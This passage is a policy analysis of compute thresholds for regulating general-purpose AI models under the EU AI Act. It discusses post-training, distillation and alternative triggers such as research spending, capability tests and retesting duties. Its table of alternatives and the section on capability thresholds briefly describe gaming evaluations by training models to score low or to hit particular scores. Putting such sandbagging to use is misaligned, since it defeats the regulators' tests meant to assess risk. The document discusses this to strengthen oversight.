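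The European test applies to some companies. If press reports about Cursor's Composer 2 are right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the developer of the base model, far above the test's one-third threshold. The European Commission expected few companies to meet the test in 2025 and more to meet it later. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of developers who fine-tune models.

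The guidelines justify the limit partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's systemic risk. This makes sense for large modifications, but it doesn't show that small ones are predictable. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They knew of no technique that could limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

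Small modifications can also have large effects. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers for Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have materially changed what open-weight models can do with far less than a third of the original compute. In the better-known case of OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Together with longer thinking on each answer, that training raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. An outsider who achieved the same gain with the same proportion of compute would have had no duties under the one-third test.

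A more basic limit of the compute test is that someone who downloads a model to help build a weapon won't notify the Commission, however much compute they use. A low threshold for outsiders who modify a model would therefore mostly affect honest companies. The law can reduce the risk of weapons misuse mainly by requiring the original developer, before it publishes the weights, to consider what later training could add.

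### The case for using compute

Compute is a practical way for regulators to decide which of the many thousands of AI models deserve attention. Developers plan their compute before training, so they know early whether the law will apply, but they can only measure a model's capabilities afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that compute is a single number that outsiders can check, and that it roughly tracks both capability and cost. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies, which couldn't afford to cross it.

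The article recommends using compute to trigger further scrutiny and other evidence to decide what happens next. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made much the same case in 2024, arguing that compute was the most suitable first filter available but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs.

Compute thresholds probably still work well as a first filter for the largest developers. Under the EU rules, a flagship model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining is covered however little compute its post-training uses. Its developer must then keep assessing its risks throughout its life, including after further training. The filter is weaker for smaller models that get much of their ability from post-training or distillation, and for models that other companies have improved.

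Compute is also fairly hard to hide, at least on the scale of a large pretraining run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers estimate their compute in two ways. One is the rule of thumb above. The other multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Regulators could compare the two estimates and check them against cloud companies' records.

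These checks can catch a developer that hides most of a training run, but not one that is slightly over the limit. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than ten times as implausible. A developer could leave out a post-training run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without creating a gap that large. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to spot than pretraining, because much of the work is generating answers, which models also do for customers.

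Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check might work better for post-training. They intend it to find developers that under-report, but it would also pick out a model from an honest developer with excellent post-training data, and a regulator would probably want to know about that model too.

### The case against

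In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that compute has become a worse guide to capability since the EU drafted the AI Act, for three reasons. Some kinds of training add much more capability per operation than others. Developers also use compute in ways that aren't counted in the totals. And a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and computing power it has when people use it.

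The difference in capability per operation means that counting all post-training compute would not be enough. Suppose each post-training operation adds as much capability as *w* pretraining operations. The adjusted total for the model just below the threshold would be:

8 × 10²⁴ + *w* × 1.5 × 10²⁴

The law effectively sets *w* to 1. The model would cross the EU threshold if *w* were above 1.33. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training improves a model as much as ten times more pretraining would. If that were true of this model's post-training, *w* would be 48.

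Regulators can't just write *w* = 48 into the law, because the right value depends on the task. Epoch AI's full range of 1 to 100 times would put *w* anywhere from 0 to 528. The right value would also change with data quality and each new training method.

Compute totals can leave out much of the compute behind a distilled model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never releases it. The company then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data with that model and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on the data. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed some of these cases by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5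 million of compute.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds more broadly in 2024. She argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ had no clear scientific basis, and that a focus on training compute ignores data quality and better methods. Erben and colleagues accept several of these points but reply that regulators can adjust the threshold as data and methods improve, and that the Commission can designate a model a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

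Adjusting the threshold is not a convincing answer to better post-training. If better data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, the threshold must fall to keep catching it. But Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ already covers too many models for regulators to examine properly. They want to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A single threshold can't do this and also catch smaller models with exceptional post-training.

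The European Commission's power to designate models is a better answer. The Commission can use it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's criteria include the quality or size of the training data, so expensive expert data could count in favour of designation. A developer can contest a designation later, and one that crosses the compute threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is exceptionally harmless. The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, which is sensible when later training could remove them. But to designate a model below the threshold, officials must first notice it, because its developer has no duty to notify them.

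### What else could trigger the duties

The main alternatives would catch different gains and give companies different ways to avoid them:

| Trigger | What it would catch | Main cost | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | All models from a big developer, including small and heavily post-trained ones | Covers some harmless models | Move research to a partner or record it as product development |
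| Measured capability | Any gain that shows up in the tests | Expensive tests with no agreed standard | Choose easy tests or train the model to do badly on them |
| Spending on post-training data | Large purchases of expert work | Reveals commercial secrets | Use its own staff or record the data as test material |
| Material training since the last test | Gains from the developer's later training | Repeated testing | Divide the training into small updates |

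In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a threshold based on a company's research spending. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments about which compute to count. A spending threshold would cover the company in the distillation example because its total research spending would include the large model it never released.

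A spending threshold would have to be fairly low to cover all the strong developers. Based on Denain and Wu's estimates, a $1 billion threshold would probably miss MiniMax and Z.ai, while a $100 million threshold might include many companies that do nothing dangerous. California's revenue test could miss a new company that spends heavily on research before it earns much.

Regulators ultimately care about capability, and a threshold based on it would catch gains from data, distillation and new methods. The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and uses compute only to presume that a model has them. The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published studies on how to identify such capabilities and on using safety benchmarks or a model's reach as criteria.

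But a legal threshold based on test scores would have all the problems of elicitation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers could train models to get particular scores, and that different evaluators might reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer would also have a reason not to try hard to elicit its model's abilities. With a compute threshold, poor elicitation doesn't affect whether the law applies.

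Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing both a modified model and the original and comparing the results. They prefer to compare profiles of broad capabilities, but also describe a measure of how often the two versions give the same answers, adjusted for chance agreement. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 100 of them about virology, and fine-tuning changes half of the virology answers and nothing else. The two versions would still agree on 99.5% of the questions, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need a separate virology test.

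Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a legal threshold based on spending on post-training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues come closest, listing the cost of a modification and the amount and variety of data among possible indicators that a model has changed. They set no thresholds, and recommend experiments to test whether these indicators predict changes in behaviour. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary does not have to include what they paid experts to produce that content.

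Biden's executive order did take some account of the type of data, lowering its reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that regulators may struggle to verify how much of the training data is biological, or to decide how much should count when the data is mixed. A general language model trained on $20 million of expert biology tasks would not have fallen under the lower threshold, because most of its training data would be about other things.

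A fixed threshold for data spending would probably work badly. Some expensive data is useless, and some developers could get good data without buying any, such as a state with its own experts or a company that generates hacking tasks automatically. Confidential disclosure of data spending would be more useful, especially if developers had to report biology and cybersecurity separately. A regulator that learned of a sudden $20 million purchase of virology tasks would have a good reason to ask for new tests, even if training on them took very little compute.

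Requiring new tests after material training would most directly address models that change after an evaluation. Existing rules already partly do this. California requires a new report for a substantially modified frontier model, and the EU requires continuous risk assessment for models above its threshold. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before additional reinforcement learning would go further.

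"Material" is hard to define. A percentage of compute would repeat the weakness of the one-third test, and relying on the developer's judgement would let a company in a hurry decide that every update was minor. A better rule would require a test after a fixed period or after a large change in capability, compute or data spending, whichever came first. The developer would have to add up all changes since the last full test, so it couldn't avoid a test by training in small steps. This would still require a lot of testing.

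A retesting duty also needs another rule to decide which developers it covers. If it applied only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in the first example could keep improving its model with expert data and never have to test it, as long as total compute stayed below the threshold. It would be better to cover a developer if either its research spending or its model's compute is high enough, and then require new tests whenever training, data or capability changes substantially.
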